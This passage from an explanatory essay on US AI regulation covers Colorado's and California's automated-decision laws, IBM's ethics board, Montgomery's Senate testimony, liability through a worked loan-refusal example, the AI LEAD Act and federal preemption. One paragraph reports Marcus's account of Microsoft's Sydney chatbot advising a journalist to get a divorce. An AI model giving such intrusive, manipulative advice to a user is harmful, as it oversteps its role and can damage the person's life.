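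On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that eliminates the impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to mounting concern about overregulation. It points to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and to an agreement that month by EU bodies to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. That agreement postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

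Colorado has kept mostly disclosure requirements. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires deployers, from January 1, 2027, to notify people before automated technology materially influences a decision about matters such as a job, a loan, housing or health care. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person may then ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and may not simply default to the software's answer. This gives people more than Montgomery's written version, which would let a company say that nobody was available, but less than her spoken one.

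Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what its known limits are, and, as far as they know, what categories of data they used to train it. This disclosure would be much like an AI Factsheet, which also goes to business customers and not to the public.

California's new rules on automated decisions start the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that companies must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. That is closer to Montgomery's spoken testimony. But the rules apply only where software makes the decision without real human involvement, so employers could avoid them much as they have in New York. Colorado's law covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result.

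Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's law. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. For the first budget year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take two fifths of one employee's time.

His office has said it will first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding. He was writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose AI commission included Montgomery in 2023. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and complained that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance. The consumer group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again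 Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed "many important safety and testing requirements", and in October it and two allied groups asked the state for stronger rules. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Companies testing themselves

Montgomery's plan would have avoided one of New York's mistakes. If her common definition of high-risk uses covered every hiring decision that software influences, an employer could not escape it by adding a recruiter to the process. Congress could also require each large employer to file either an assessment or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. An employer that filed nothing would then plainly be breaking the law. Montgomery did not propose this requirement, but it fits her idea of attestation.

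Her plan is weaker on testing. Companies would attest only that they had carried out an assessment, so the employer with an impact ratio of 0.60 could sign truthfully and change nothing. It could also choose the data and the period it tested. Altman proposed independent audits in which experts would say whether a model met stated safety thresholds. He did not have hiring in mind, but an outside examiner and a passing mark would together fix both problems.

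New York required an independent auditor but set no passing standard, and it let employers decide whether they needed an audit. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against independent audits, but they suggest that making auditors independent achieves little unless a regulator knows who is using these tools and acts on bad audit results.

A passing mark for bias is harder to set than one for safety. If the law banned every tool with a ratio below 0.80, some employers would be tempted to raise women's scores to reach that threshold, even though federal law forbids adjusting employment test scores by sex or race. It would be better to treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate. The company would have to show that whatever causes the gap matters for the job, and an outside auditor would check the explanation against the company's data.

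California will soon try the attestation part. Its privacy regulations require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to complete risk assessments, and an executive must attest to them under penalty of perjury. The regulations do not prescribe a bias test like New York's. But the state can require a business to submit the full assessment within 30 days, so an executive who attests to work that nobody did runs a real risk of being caught. The first attestations are due on April 1, 2028.

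## Who answers when AI causes harm

In her written testimony, Montgomery called on companies that develop or use AI to start by policing themselves. Each would name a lead AI ethics official responsible for its AI strategy and set up an ethics board or similar body to help carry it out. She wrote that a company that would not state its principles and build the teams to live up to them "has no business in the marketplace", but she did not say who would remove such a company.

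### IBM's ethics board

IBM formed its own AI ethics board in 2019. In a report for the board's fifth anniversary, IBM (2024) described how projects reach the board. Employees known as AI Ethics Focal Points first review the AI uses their business unit proposes. They ask what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for harm. They handle some risks themselves and send other projects to the board. A project may then go ahead under conditions. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board.

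All the board members quoted in the report work for IBM, and one manages its data and AI software products. Insiders have the advantage that they can examine a project long before any regulator hears of it. But they are judging their own employer's business, and the report does not give the number of projects they have stopped or changed.

The only decision Montgomery described to the Senate was IBM's decision to stop offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis products. She wrote that the board was "central" to this decision, which she attributed to the technology's risk and the public debate about its use. If IBM's account is accurate, the board can help end a product line. The decision fits a little awkwardly with precision regulation because IBM could have kept selling the technology for safer uses, though a company can be more cautious than it wants the law to be.

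Marcus thought the large technology companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us". He objected that the sums at stake were enormous and that "missions drift". OpenAI, for example, had promised to work free of any need for financial return, but seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft. He also told Booker about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that advised a journalist to get a divorce. Marcus would have withdrawn it temporarily, but Microsoft kept it on the market. IBM and Microsoft each had to decide whether to pull a troubling product, and nobody outside the company could decide for them.

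There is little independent evidence on whether such boards work. The World Economic Forum and a Santa Clara University ethics center published a case study of IBM's approach, but even the author who summarized it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute disclosed that she was collaborating with an IBM research team. Francesca Rossi, who led that team, also co-chaired the ethics board.

Montgomery argued that companies would behave responsibly because otherwise "customers will vote with their wallets". But IBM's customers are businesses. When a bank uses IBM's software to turn down a loan, the applicant has no IBM contract to cancel. An ethics board cannot compensate her, so she needs a regulator or a court.

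### Reasonable care and the right to sue

Lindsey Graham gave the senators' usual example of what had gone wrong with social media. A mother complains three times that an app's users are bullying her child, but the company ignores her, although its terms of use promise to prevent bullying. The child dies by suicide, and the family cannot sue. When asked about liability for such harm, Montgomery said IBM had been "publicly advocating to condition liability on a reasonable care standard", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

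She was referring to IBM's 2019 proposal on Section 230, which borrowed the standard from a 2017 paper by Danielle Citron and Ben Wittes. A platform would keep its immunity only if it took reasonable steps against unlawful uses of its service, such as quickly finding and deleting child sexual abuse material. Insurance Journal's *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook, Other Internet Platforms* (2019) noted that this would mostly affect social media and change less for IBM. It also said companies could face many lawsuits while courts decided what reasonable care means.

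Reasonable care in this sense is a condition for keeping an immunity. It does not create a new right to sue, so the mother in Graham's example would still need a legal ground such as negligence. It is also unclear whether AI developers have this immunity, because it covers what other people post, and a chatbot generates its own answers. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection. Marcus also distinguished reproducing content from generating it, but later warned that nobody knew for certain whether Section 230 applied.

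Senator Hawley doubted that a new agency would stay independent of the industry, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a federal private right of action, which would let harmed individuals sue instead of leaving enforcement to public agencies. They could sue alone or as a class over harms such as medical or election misinformation.

Altman thought people could already sue. Marcus did not want to rule out litigation, but said Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and that cases can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself. He is probably right about large American companies, which may fix a product years before any verdict because they fear one. The threat would do little to deter a foreign operator producing billions of pieces of misinformation, which was one of Marcus's examples.

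Hawley then offered Montgomery the last word. She had barely begun when Blumenthal said the duty of care she had proposed fit well with letting people sue.

Montgomery said that "AI is not a shield." If a company discriminates in lending or hiring because it relied too heavily on an AI tool, she said, it is responsible today, just as it would be if a person had made the decision.

### Her written answers in June

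On June 5, she took what looks like the opposite position in her answers to questions for the record, which senators can send a witness after a hearing. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) asked for enforcement by agencies with technical expertise, "rather than through a private right of action". She also wanted federal preemption, meaning a federal law would displace state laws "addressing similar concerns".

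In reply to a question from Durbin, Montgomery disagreed with Altman that AI needed a new liability framework. She wrote that AI might cause a new kind of harm in "discrete situations", but that courts could mostly work through the questions using existing common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. She again opposed extending Section 230's protection to AI. She also supported a national privacy law, which could hold companies accountable for AI systems that make important decisions about people.

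Montgomery may never have agreed to Hawley's idea. Blumenthal had put two things into one sentence, and she may have been confirming only that IBM supported a duty of care. She then turned straight to laws that already hold companies responsible, which fits that reading, and she didn't propose a new right to sue anywhere else in her testimony. But Hawley had been pressing his plan for several minutes, and without one more sentence from her to clarify, a senator listening to her answer would reasonably have concluded that IBM accepted it.

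The written answers also leave more room for lawsuits than they first appear to. Common law works largely through private suits, so leaving AI harms to it means accepting that victims will sue. IBM's position is consistent if people can keep suing over harms the law already recognizes, while only agencies enforce new duties such as impact assessments. Montgomery probably meant this, though it is much narrower than "exactly right" suggested.

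Preemption complicates this reading, because most American common law is state law. If Congress displaced state laws on "similar concerns" and courts took that to include negligence claims, the law she was counting on would no longer apply. Congress could exempt such claims, but she did not ask it to.

### A bank refuses a loan

Suppose a bank buys a scoring tool from a software supplier. The tool unlawfully gives women lower scores, and the bank refuses a woman a loan she should have received. She borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, which costs her an extra $3,000.

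Under existing law, the applicant can sue the bank. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gives her that right, and the bank can't defend itself by blaming the software. So Montgomery's best example of AI not shielding a company from liability depends on a right to sue that Congress had already created. The applicant would find it harder to hold the supplier liable, because it did not decide on her loan and probably never dealt with her. The bank can try to recover the money from the supplier, but if their contract caps the supplier's liability at $1,000 per claim, the bank is left paying $2,000.

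The proposals in Montgomery's written answers would not change that outcome. They would add a duty to test the tool, and a banking regulator could act against a bank that skipped the test, but the applicant could not sue over the missing test. She would still have to prove discrimination, which is difficult without seeing the tool or anyone else's scores. Preemption might also eliminate any additional claim under her state's AI law.

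Hawley's proposal would have let her sue under a new federal law. He did not say at the hearing whether the bank or the supplier would have to pay, or what she would need to prove. He and Durbin settled both points in a bill they introduced on September 29, 2025.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) treats AI systems as products and puts most of the liability on developers. The supplier would owe the applicant $3,000 if it failed to take reasonable care in designing the tool, which includes choosing training data and testing, and that failure caused her loss. She would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, but a court could infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of loss. A developer would also be strictly liable, however careful it was, if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

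Under the bill, a court would normally have to dismiss the bank from a claim at the bank's request if the supplier was before the court and able to pay. The bank would lose that protection if it had substantially modified the tool or deliberately misused it. If the supplier was bankrupt or out of reach, the bank might have to pay instead. A court probably couldn't enforce the $1,000 cap, because the bill voids contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

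The bill does not repeal the 1974 act, and the applicant might still need it. Suppose the scores are fair but the bank sets a cutoff that unlawfully excludes women. If the supplier expected its customers to choose their own cutoffs, the bank has not substantially modified the tool. The bill might then give her no claim against either company, but she could still sue the bank under the 1974 act.

The bill's main advantage is that it reaches the supplier, which may be the only company able to fix a biased tool for every bank that uses it. Montgomery's written answers contain a good argument for this, because they define precision regulation as aiming rules at whoever is "best equipped to remediate problems". When the flaw is in the tool itself, that is often the supplier. IBM is such a supplier, so the principle would sometimes aim rules at IBM itself.

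### From accountability to preemption

IBM kept arguing for accountability after the hearing. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote in an op-ed that the law should make those who create and deploy AI "accountable, not immune to liability". He thought a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm. He also rejected licensing outright, whereas Montgomery had told Graham "potentially". *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, an article from autumn 2023, reported his view that companies would be more likely to build safe systems if violators could end up in court.

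Durbin later defended the 2025 bill in much the same way. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI Companies*, a statement from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, he said that letting victims sue would force companies to develop their products "with safety in mind". Krishna's op-ed did not go as far as supporting a new right to sue. The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 still listed its referral to committee on the day of introduction as the latest action.

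IBM meanwhile kept pushing for preemption, asking the Trump administration to work with Congress on a law that would override state AI laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). That summer Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna said he was "actually sorry" that the effort had failed. Asked which AI rules the federal government should impose, he pointed to existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection and named no new ones in the condensed version that Axios published.

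This is a considerable change from 2023, when Montgomery asked for preemption along with federal duties to disclose AI and test high-risk systems. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Krishna did say there should be federal legislation, so he may have seen the moratorium as a stopgap. Even so, people would have lost state protections while they waited for Congress.

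President Trump took up the same cause in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law, since an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

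Members of Congress disagree about how much to leave to the states. The Durbin-Hawley bill, *S. 2937* (2025), would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states adopt stronger protections. Liccardo's bill would shield some developers from state liability. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June 2026 draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the laws it would preempt as those on AI development. If that description is right, states could still regulate how a bank uses AI, while Congress would take over the rules for building it. Precision regulation, by contrast, would have Congress concentrate on uses.

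After Democratic gains in the November 2026 midterms, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). For now, the woman who was refused a loan can rely on the 1974 act and whatever protections her state provides.
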